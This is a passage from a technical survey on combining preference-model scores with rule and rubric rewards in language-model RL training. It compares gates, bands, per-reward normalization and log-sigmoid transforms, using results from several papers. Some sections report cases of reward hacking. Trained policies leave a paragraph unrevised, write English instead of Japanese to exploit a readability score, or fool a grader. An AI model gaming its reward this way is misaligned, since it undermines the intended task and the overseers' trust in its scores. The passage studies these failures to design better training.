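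The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Among the answers graded safe, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is partly a result of the scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to useful alternatives, because the new reward directly encourages safety education and useful alternatives.

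Human ratings give better support. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. This fits a reward that penalises worse violations more heavily, but the supervised examples had also changed, to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial one within the policy, and a refusal with alternatives.

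The experiment doesn't show whether multiplying beats adding. The comparison model learned to comply or refuse, and OpenAI reports no third model trained on $h_i+s_i$. A sum with the same severity grades and credit for indirect help might have done nearly as well. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than its predecessor o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but these released models differ even more than the two in the experiment, because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable.

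### Separate bands for passing and failing answers

Multiplying by zero gives A and D the same reward, although A is a much better piece of writing. A banded reward keeps A above D and still puts every failing answer below every passing one. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents HERO, a reward of this kind developed at Meta and tested on mathematics.

For each problem, a checker first divides the policy's answers into passes and failures. A reward model then scores them all, and HERO rescales the scores separately on each side:

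$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if the answer fails,}\\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,u & \text{if it passes,}\end{cases}
\qquad u=\frac{q-q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}}-q_{\text{low}}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $q$ is the reward model's score for the answer, and $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict. So $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring of these answers to about 1 for the highest-scoring. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Failing answers end up between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passing answers between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. The two ranges can't overlap as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1.

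With both half-widths at 0.1, the blue-sky answers come out as follows.

| Answer | Product | Advantage | Banded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the limit, vivid | 0 | −0.82 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| B: within the limit, clear | 3 | +1.63 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| C: within the limit, bare | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| D: over the limit, muddled | 0 | −0.82 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

If the preference model gave A a score of 40 instead of 4, A's banded reward would still be 0.1. Adding a constant to all the preference scores has no effect either, since the formula subtracts the lowest score. The drawback is that bands discard how far one response outscores another. If B and C had scored 3.01 and 3.00, they would still get 1.1 and 0.9.

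In place of a rubric, HERO uses a checker that compares the final answer with a known solution. In place of a general preference model, it uses AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained to score mathematical solutions, which estimates correctness rather than tone or clarity.

The checkers and the reward model make different mistakes. Tao and colleagues tested them on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to check automatically, for instance because the answer is a set that can be written in several orders. The best checker passed none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. The reward model, with a pass mark of 1, passed 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

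The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks that a checker can mark and two that it can't. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference solution.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
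| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO led in every row. Its lead was largest after training on problems the checker could mark reliably, when it scored 66.3, against 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. When the training problems were hard to check, HERO beat the better of the two by only about two points. Bands seem to help most when the verdicts that separate them are accurate. HERO also had the best averages with a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, but after training on easy-to-check problems it lost to both baselines on one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks.

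An appendix compares HERO's bands with plain addition. The team blended the checker's verdict and the reward model's score with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the checker. On the easy-to-check benchmarks, the best blend scored 58.7, almost the same as the checker alone. On hard-to-check problems, the blends scored between 60.2 and 61.4, while HERO scored 73.2. The hard-to-check results appear to cover only one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, because HERO's score there in the main results is also 73.2. The checker alone scored 61.0 on that benchmark, so adding the reward model's score gained essentially nothing.

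Part of HERO's lead comes from a step separate from the bands, which gives more influence to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The formula multiplies all the rewards for a problem by the same factor, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the standard deviation. The paper's heading calls the step "advantage reweighting", so the team presumably applied the factor after that division. Without reweighting, HERO scored 60.8 and 69.4, still 2.1 and 8.0 points above the best blend. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems and the team sampled one answer to each, so a score near 70 has a standard error of nearly three points. The eight-point gap is probably real, but the 3.8 points credited to reweighting could be noise.

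The blend may also have been a weak baseline. In the appendix, the team doesn't explain how it scaled the reward model's scores before adding them, and these scores can easily differ by several points between answers. If the team added them unscaled with equal weights, a one-point lead in those scores would cancel the checker's verdict. A better-scaled sum might have closed some of the gap.

### Using a rubric to reject a whole group

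A rule can also decide whether a set of answers is used for training at all. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rubric out of the reward and uses it to accept or reject all the answers to a prompt as a group.

The policy writes out its reasoning before each answer, and their reward measures how probable the model finds a known reference answer after that reasoning, rather than using a preference score. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of the reference answer's $j$-th token (a word or part of one) after reasoning $i$, the reward is a weighted average, $\sum_j \omega_j\,p_{ij}$, with very high and very low probabilities clipped. The weights favour tokens whose probability changes most from one piece of reasoning to another. Most tokens in a long reference answer are equally predictable whatever the reasoning, so a plain average would obscure differences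 in the few tokens whose probabilities help distinguish good reasoning from bad.

This reward nearly always differs between answers, even when they are all useless. In one task, the policy has to revise a paragraph from a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. It sometimes learned to return the paragraph unchanged when trained on certainty alone. Whole groups of answers contained no revision, but their rewards still differed slightly, and GRPO turned these differences into full-sized updates by dividing by the standard deviation.

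To prevent this, the model uses each prompt and its reference answer to draft up to ten yes-or-no criteria, and a check confirms that the reference answer meets them all. Each group of 16 answers must then pass two tests. At least one answer must meet each criterion, though different answers may meet different ones, and the four answers with the highest certainty reward must each meet at least 60% of the criteria. If the group fails either test, training skips it, and the prompt comes up again in a later pass through the data. Over training, the gate rejected 19.6% of groups on paragraph revision and 10.4% on medical questions.

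The table shows how often o4-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to that of the same model before training.

| Training signal | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty alone | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Rubric score alone | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| Equal-weight sum of the two | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| Certainty with rubric gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| Certainty with rubric gate, prompts filtered | 63.7% | 57.6% |

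The sum did worse than either of its parts, and on paragraph revision the policy again stopped revising. Xu and colleagues compare the sum with the last row, which is 9.1 and 5.5 points higher, but that row also benefits from a filter that drops prompts on which the certainty reward barely varies. Without the filter, the gate beats the sum by 7.0 and 4.0 points and certainty alone by 3.8 and 1.9.

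The rubric judgments in the two designs appear to differ, although Xu and colleagues describe them as identical. For the sum, GPT-5 wrote graded criteria and GPT-4o scored them. For the gate, the starting version of the model being trained wrote and judged yes-or-no criteria. The team also tried only one weighting of the two scores. The result is good evidence that a rubric can help without adding points to the reward, but weaker evidence that adding its points is a mistake.

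This result may also not carry over to a hybrid with a preference model. When Xu and colleagues calculate certainty, they replace the policy's own final answer with the reference answer, so the reward never depends on what the policy wrote there. The gate was the only part of training that evaluated the policy's final answer. A preference model would score that answer directly and would probably penalize an unrevised paragraph to some extent, so a gate would add less.

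The policy learned to follow the criteria even though it received no direct reward for meeting them. On unseen prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 46.2% to 81.4% for paragraph revision and from 51.7% to 77.6% for medical questions. Some of that rise could come from the certainty reward, since the criteria and the reward derive from the same reference answers.

Group rejection differs from a gate on single answers because it keeps or skips the whole group. In the blue-sky group, A has the highest preference score and breaks the only rule. If the top quarter of a group, here just A, had to pass the rule, training would skip all four answers and learn nothing from the contrast between A and B. If A's score were 2.9, just below B's 3, the group would pass. Training would then use only the preference scores, and A would get a positive advantage despite breaking the rule.

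### What a wrong verdict costs

Making a rule decisive also makes the grader's mistakes on that rule decisive. If the grader wrongly fails an answer on one of ten equally weighted criteria, the answer loses a tenth of its rule score when the criteria are summed, but its entire score when that criterion is a gate.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, using rubrics with essential and additional criteria and no preference model. They set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, because a weighted sum would let additional criteria make up for essential ones. Their specially trained grader matched the combined judgment of several stronger models on 95.0% of criteria. It matched that judgment on every criterion for only 87.3% of answers, with rubrics that averaged just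 over three criteria each.

Longer rubrics would fare worse. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria, and does so independently, an answer that meets ten essential criteria gets through the gate with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In practice some of the errors would be wrong passes, so fewer good answers would lose their reward. Wrong passes have their own cost, since an answer that fools the grader gains access to the whole of the other score. Yu and colleagues' grader gave undeserved credit in 11.5% of cases where a response stated no final answer, and in 18.0% of cases where the team had written the response to deceive it. (Trust-anchored gating, which a later section covers, is one attempt to make gates harder to exploit.)

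Designers can soften the gate. Yu and colleagues let an answer through if it only partly meets one essential criterion, but not if it only partly meets two. Designers can also multiply the reward by the grader's estimated probability of a pass, so that a doubtful case loses only some of its reward. This may help less than it seems to, because graders tend to be very confident. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes that their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them behave much like plain verdicts. A looser alternative requires only that the policy's average rule score stay above a minimum, and training adjusts the penalty for falling below it.

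Bands don't solve this problem. A correct answer that HERO's checker wrongly fails gets at most $\alpha$, while any answer that passes gets at least $1-\beta$. With half-widths of 0.1, the wrongly failed answer is still at least 0.8 points behind every answer that passes. A higher score within its band can only move it ahead of other failed answers.

### When every answer fails

A pass-or-fail gate also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every answer to a prompt fails, because all the answers tie at zero. Bands do address this problem. Groups with no passing answer are common when a rule is demanding. If the policy follows a rule 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no pass about 66% of the time. With 64 answers, the figure falls to about 4%, but generating them takes eight times as much compute.

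Under bands, failing answers still receive different scores. HERO's results suggest these differences are useful in mathematics. In training runs on easy-to-check problems, spreading out the scores of only the passing answers raised accuracy on the hard-to-check test from 62.2% to 65.2%. Spreading out only the failing answers' scores raised it to 68.4%, and doing both raised it to 73.2%. An incorrect solution can be nearly right, and a reward model trained on mathematics can often score it above one with more serious errors.

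But in a group where every answer fails, the width of the band gives no protection. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so bands of 0.1 and 0.01 yield practically the same advantages as the reward model would alone. Training therefore follows the reward model at full strength on these prompts, where the checker doesn't distinguish between the answers. When Tao and colleagues trained only on the reward model's score, using problems that are hard to check, its average rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to roughly zero. HERO didn't collapse like this in the reported runs, but a training set on which nearly everything fails would bring it close to the same conditions.

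HERO therefore trains on a group in which every answer fails, while Xu and colleagues' gate in Direct Reasoning Optimization discards it. Each choice suits the reward used, because a higher score from a mathematics model often means that a wrong solution is closer to a right one, whereas an answer that made no attempt at the task could still raise certainty about a reference paragraph. For a hybrid with a general preference model, the better choice depends on whether the failing answer people like most is also the one nearest to passing. In the blue-sky example it isn't. If all four answers ran over 80 words, the preference model would reinforce the most vivid one, and nothing would push the policy to write less.

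Discarding the group doesn't guarantee progress either. In *FACES*, gating only reduced the share of groups in which a critical failure received the highest advantage from 14.9% to 11.1%. A bad answer can still rank first if no other answer in its group is better.

A graded rule ranks failing answers more usefully. If the rule score fell gradually with each word over the limit, a 90-word answer would beat a 150-word one even though both fail. OpenAI's safety score is graded this way for minor violations. Yu and colleagues get a similar effect by rescaling each criterion within the group. If no answer reaches the pass mark on a graded criterion, the best one gets half credit for it and the worst gets none. Half credit counts as partly meeting the criterion, so the best answer can still get through the gate and give the policy something to improve on. The cap at half prevents the least bad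 answer in a failing group from earning full credit.

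## How do score scales and normalization change the weights a designer chose?

The effect of a rule weight of 2 depends on how widely the preference scores vary. A rule score usually lies between 0 and 1, but a preference score has no fixed zero and, in practice, no fixed unit. Only the lack of a fixed unit causes problems when the two scores are added. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead has a fixed meaning only if the preference model's predictions are accurate. Another model, trained for longer or on raters who agreed more often, might rank the same answers identically but spread their scores over twice the range.

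Suppose such a model gives the blue-sky answers 8, 6, 2 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. At a rule weight of 2, the advantage of A, the vivid answer that breaks the word limit, rises from +0.53 to +0.90, the same as that of the compliant answer B. Training now discourages A only if the weight is above 8, instead of above 4.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Under GRPO this is

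$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, with its weight already multiplied in, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma_{\text{total}}$, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. The two blue-sky scores happen to be uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1.58 for preference and 0.5 for the rule. With a rule weight of 1, the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with the preference score and only 0.30 with the rule score. A weight of 2 changes these to 0.85 and 0.53. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, since it scales every advantage in a group by the same factor.

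OpenAI's fitted weights take the preference model's scale into account, but a team that switches to another preference model has to fit them again.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Another option is to put both scores on a common scale before adding them. MO-GRPO does this within each group of answers, and so does GDPO, a later method from NVIDIA that Liu, Dong and colleagues describe in *GDPO* (2026). With a weight $v$ for each score, the advantage of answer $i$ is

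$$A_i = v_{\text{pref}}\,\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + v_{\text{rule}}\,\frac{s_i-\text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

MO-GRPO sets both weights to 1. GDPO allows other weights and adds a final step that divides all the advantages in a training batch by their standard deviation. That step changes the size of the update but not the balance between the two scores. The open-source training library TRL offers the method as a setting called "normalize_then_sum", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

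With equal weights, and before any batch step, the blue-sky advantages are +0.26 for A, +1.63 for B, +0.37 for C and −2.26 for D. They would be the same if the preference scores were 8, 6, 2 and 0, so a designer can replace the preference model without retuning the weights to its scale. B is well ahead, but training still makes A slightly more likely. The result is proportional to what a plain sum would give with a weight of

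$$w_{\text{effective}}=\frac{v_{\text{rule}}}{v_{\text{pref}}}\cdot\frac{\text{std}(r)}{\text{std}(s)}=\frac{1.58}{0.5}\approx 3.2,$$

which is below the 4 that it takes to discourage A. The designer would have to raise $v_{\text{rule}}$ above 1.26.

This figure of 3.2 belongs to one group of answers. With the same equal weights, other groups would give very different values.

| Group | Spread of preference scores | Answers that pass the rule | Effective weight of the rule |
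|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-sky answers | 1.58 | 2 of 4 | 3.2 |
| Rule almost always followed | 1.58 | 15 of 16 | 6.5 |
| Rule almost never followed | 1.58 | 1 of 64 | 12.7 |
| Answers of nearly equal appeal | 0.10 | 2 of 4 | 0.2 |

Some of this variation is useful, because each remaining violation is penalized more heavily as the policy learns to follow a rule and violations become rare. But the importance of a word limit doesn't depend on how many of the policy's attempts met it. The last row of the table is also hard to defend. If the preference model gives four answers nearly the same score, the rule should determine their ranking, yet normalization stretches a lead of a fifth of a point until it counts as much as passing the rule.

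The stretching also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by a group's standard deviation, the minimum noise in the update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum, other things being equal. Normalizing each reward separately exposes each score to this risk. If a grader reports pass probabilities and gives four compliant answers 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, their normalized rule scores are −1, +1, +1 and −1, exactly as if two had failed. Strict pass-or-fail scores avoid this problem, because four passes tie and the rule has no effect on that group.

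*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes GOPO, a method that keeps the order of preference scores but discards their size. The blue-sky answers might then get 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1. This gives the preference score a fixed range, so a rule weight would mean the same on every prompt, but a near-tie still counts as much as a clear win. GOPO itself uses only a preference score, with no rules added.

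### What "reward collapse" means

Liu and colleagues normalize the rewards separately for a different reason. They argue that GRPO discards information by adding the rewards before normalizing, a problem they call reward collapse. Suppose two answers are each scored on two pass-or-fail rules. Their totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. With the paper's version of the standard deviation, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases, even though the lead is larger when the totals are 0 and 2. GDPO, which normalizes each reward before adding them, gives −1.41 and +1.41 in that case and ±0.71 in the other two.

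Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRL*, an Apple project on image captions. They prove that if the competing answers stay fixed, GRPO gives an answer the same advantage for the same total reward, however that total is split among the individual rewards. GDPO can distinguish between different splits. Their rewards for accuracy, coverage and language came from prompted judges, with no trained preference model.

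If the designer chose the weights deliberately, two answers with the same weighted total are equally good by the designer's standard, so treating them alike isn't clearly a fault. GDPO separates them because it changes how much each reward counts relative to the others.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first two of three answers pass only the first rule and the third passes only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights those advantages are also zero because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

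In a hybrid reward, exact ties between totals should be rare because preference scores are seldom identical. The change in effective weights is likely to matter more than ties.

### Experiments with per-reward normalization

NVIDIA's experiments used rules and automatic checks, with no learned preference score. In the first experiment, small Qwen models learned to call software tools, earning up to 1 point for correct format and between −3 and 3 points for the correctness of the call. Averaged over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

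The second task was mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of competition problems. In the "gated" rows, an answer could earn the length point only if it was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
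| GRPO, gated length point | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length point | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, with or without the gate. But without the gate, both methods left the model less accurate than it was before training, because learning the easy length rule first reduced its accuracy.

Lowering the weight on length didn't reliably correct this. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. Under GRPO, a weight cancels out in any group where only the length reward varies. When the length reward also required a correct answer, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect. Normalization can correct for a difference in scale, but not for one reward being much easier to earn than the other.

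*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) later found less benefit from GDPO. It trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards, which were again checks and code metrics, with no preference model. GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest, 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method beat both at every size, and beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. That method keeps the designer's weighted sum and changes only the number GRPO divides by, replacing the standard deviation of the total with a value based on the correlations between rewards.

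For the blue-sky group with a weight of 2, CorrGRPO gives +0.71, +1.41, 0 and −2.12. The signs and order match GRPO's, so A still gets a positive advantage. The method therefore can't fix a badly scaled weight. With an unbounded preference score, it might also produce very large updates, because doubling all the rewards doubles the advantages.

MO-GRPO's experiments come closer to a hybrid reward. The main ones trained models to translate English using two rewards, a readability score and BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. GRPO mainly optimized readability, whose scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese sometimes wrote simple English instead, which the readability formula scored at 0.99 out of 1. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8%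 for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

On translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Adding a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language cut GRPO's rate to 1.2%. The judge then preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%, so the penalty achieved most of what MO-GRPO's normalization had.

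In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a general learned preference model, RM-Mistral-7B, with an explicit length rule. The rule gave full marks to an answer within 10% of a reference answer's length, and fewer marks the further it was from that length. The preference model tends to favour long answers, so the two scores conflicted.

| Model and training | Preference score | Length score |
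|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama, untrained | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Llama, GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO raised the preference score but made the answers longer. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict. This reading is generous, because a policy whose scores barely change has gained little from training. Giving the rewards equal influence can produce this result, because two normalized rewards that are strongly negatively correlated largely cancel, which shrinks the update. The experiment doesn't establish whether another weight would have improved the answers without making them longer, and no judge rated their quality.

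A designer also may not want every reward to have equal influence, as Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge for safety and style. They tested another way to fix the scales by measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and using those values throughout. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO and prevented the policy from exploiting readability. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. Fixed values keep the effective weight the same on every prompt, which seems preferable for a strict rule. However, the statistics differ between kinds of text, and Ichihara and colleagues found that this can make training unstable. DeepMind's running averages for Sparrow were a compromise, since they followed the scores during training without depending on a single group.

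### Turning scores into probabilities

Normalized scores are still added together, so a high preference score can make up for a broken rule. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies a nonlinear transformation to each score before adding them, to make it harder for one score to offset another.

They call an answer "good" if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, and subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary zero. They want a policy that stays close to the starting model but favours answers likely to be good, so that it writes each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}$. Maximizing a reward $u$ with the usual drift penalty yields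 a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u/\beta}$. The two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. With several properties, the reward becomes

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments are independent for a given answer, that product is the chance that the answer is good in every respect, so the sum behaves like a logical "and".

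In the paper's example, one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Both answers have the same total raw score. After the transformation, the comparison is between the products of these chances, 0.81 and about 0.45, so the balanced answer scores higher. The transformation also limits the reward for improving an already strong answer. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one.

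Wang and colleagues combined two learned preference models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, without an explicit rule. A designer could add a rule as the logarithm of the grader's pass probability. Suppose the reference answer in the blue-sky example scores 2, and the grader gives 0.95 for a pass and 0.05 for a fail.

| Answer | Chance of beating the reference | Pass probability | Product | Logarithm | Advantage |
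|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the limit, vivid | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.044 | −3.12 | −0.35 |
| B: within the limit, clear | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | −0.36 | +1.18 |
| C: within the limit, bare | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | −1.36 | +0.62 |
| D: over the limit, muddled | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | −5.12 | −1.45 |

Training now discourages A. However high its preference score, A's total cannot exceed −3.00, which is still well below C's, so the sum works like a softened gate. The designer still has to choose a balance, but does so less visibly, through the floor and the reference score. The grader needs a floor because a pass probability of exactly 0 has no finite logarithm, and a lower floor makes the rule stricter. The reference score also acts as a weight. Wang and colleagues note that lowering it for one property makes that reward level off sooner, which shifts training towards the others.

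They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. At every level of drift from the starting model, the transformed sum produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both properties. This is weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers, because the measure is close to what the transformation optimizes and the evaluator was a larger preference model trained on the same kind of data. In ablations for helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt did worse than using raw scores.

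Later work found that the log-sigmoid transformation doesn't reliably stop a policy from exploiting its preference model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on a single learned preference model, without rules. A judge compared each trained policy with the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. The policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on scores rescaled by a running mean and standard deviation won 0.03%. The log-sigmoid policy won 47.6%, about level with its starting point, though it scored slightly higher than that model on a second benchmark. The policy trained on a sigmoid of the centred score, without the logarithm, won 70.8%.

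Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit. The log-sigmoid has only an upper limit, at zero. They attribute much of the benefit of these limits to their effect on the network that predicts rewards in PPO, because extreme values destabilize it. The sigmoid helped less in GRPO, which has no such network.

A plain sigmoid would also suit a hybrid reward, although Fu and colleagues didn't test one. It puts the preference score between 0 and 1, the same range as the rule score, so with a pass-or-fail rule and a weight of 1, no failing answer could outrank a passing one. In the blue-sky example, again with a reference of 2, A's advantage would be −0.20 and B's +1.24.

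### Unequal gains inside the rule score

The rule score is often a sum too, and the scale problem recurs among its criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gain as

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid \text{satisfied}]-\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid \text{not satisfied}],$$

where $D_k$ is the grader's score for criterion $k$. A criterion with weight $w_k$ affects the expected reward through $w_k\Delta_k$. If a grader is decisive about spelling and hesitant about tone, spelling counts for more even when both weights are equal.

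Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 20, 8 and 8. An answer that satisfies only the first typically beats one that satisfies only the other two, by 20 to 16. Gains vary this much in practice. A Mistral-7B grader that scored each criterion by the log-odds of "yes" over "no" had an average gain of about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Its summed score ranked pairs correctly 99.0% of the time when the unequal gains favoured the answer that met more criteria, but 86.4% of the time when they favoured the other answer.

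Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious remedy, lowered the share of groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3%. The researchers rescaled using the true labels, which a designer wouldn't normally have. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the grader's random errors on that criterion, much as dividing by a small standard deviation does in per-reward normalization.

Their alternative limits extreme scores instead of equalizing the gains. For each prompt, it splits all the grader's scores into a low and a high cluster, then clips them to the range between the two cluster medians. This raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.2%. Mistral-7B trained with GRPO on the clipped scores averaged 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 when trained on unclipped scores and 43.3 before training. These rewards came only from a rubric grader. A hybrid would add a learned preference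 score as another term with its own gain, and clipping might stop a single extreme value from deciding the total.

The researchers also found that the benchmark's official importance weights lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups in four of ten settings, and they interpret this as evidence that importance is an unreliable basis for weights. The test can't support that conclusion, because its correct order depends only on how many criteria each answer meets. Weights that rank an answer meeting one important criterion above an answer meeting two minor ones would therefore be marked wrong.

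### Giving less weight to uninformative rules

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights according to how reliable each rule seems to be. A Llama model rated answers from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules. For each rule, the team calculated the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is low if most ratings take the same value and high if they spread evenly over many values. Rules with high entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$ the weight

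$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau=2$ by default. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. A larger $\tau$ brings the weights closer to equal.

On the safety portion of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. A preference model that started from the same pretrained reward model but gave a single overall score reached 82.7%. ENCORE summed only the ten rule scores, with no overall preference score, and the team didn't train a policy on the result.

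The method depends more on the observed correlation than on the theoretical argument. The proof treats a rule with maximum entropy as random guessing, but ratings can spread evenly from 0 to 1 and still follow quality perfectly. The problem is worse for pass-or-fail rules. A word limit that half the answers meet has the highest possible entropy for such a rule, even if the check never makes a mistake, while a rule that every answer passes has zero entropy and gets the largest weight. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), treats constant ratings as unlikely from a capable grader, but they would be common for a simple rule that the policy has already learned. A designer who mixes graded criteria with coded checks would therefore need another way to estimate how reliable the checks are.

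## Can the weights be adjusted during training?

A fixed weight has to suit the policy both early in training, when it may break a rule in half its answers, and later, when it seldom does. Instead of choosing the weight, a designer can choose how often the policy may break the rule and let training find the weight. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{pref}}(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

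where $v$ is 1 if an answer breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and $d$ is the highest violation rate the designer will accept. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

The standard solution puts a price on violations. An expression called the Lagrangian combines the goal with the limit:

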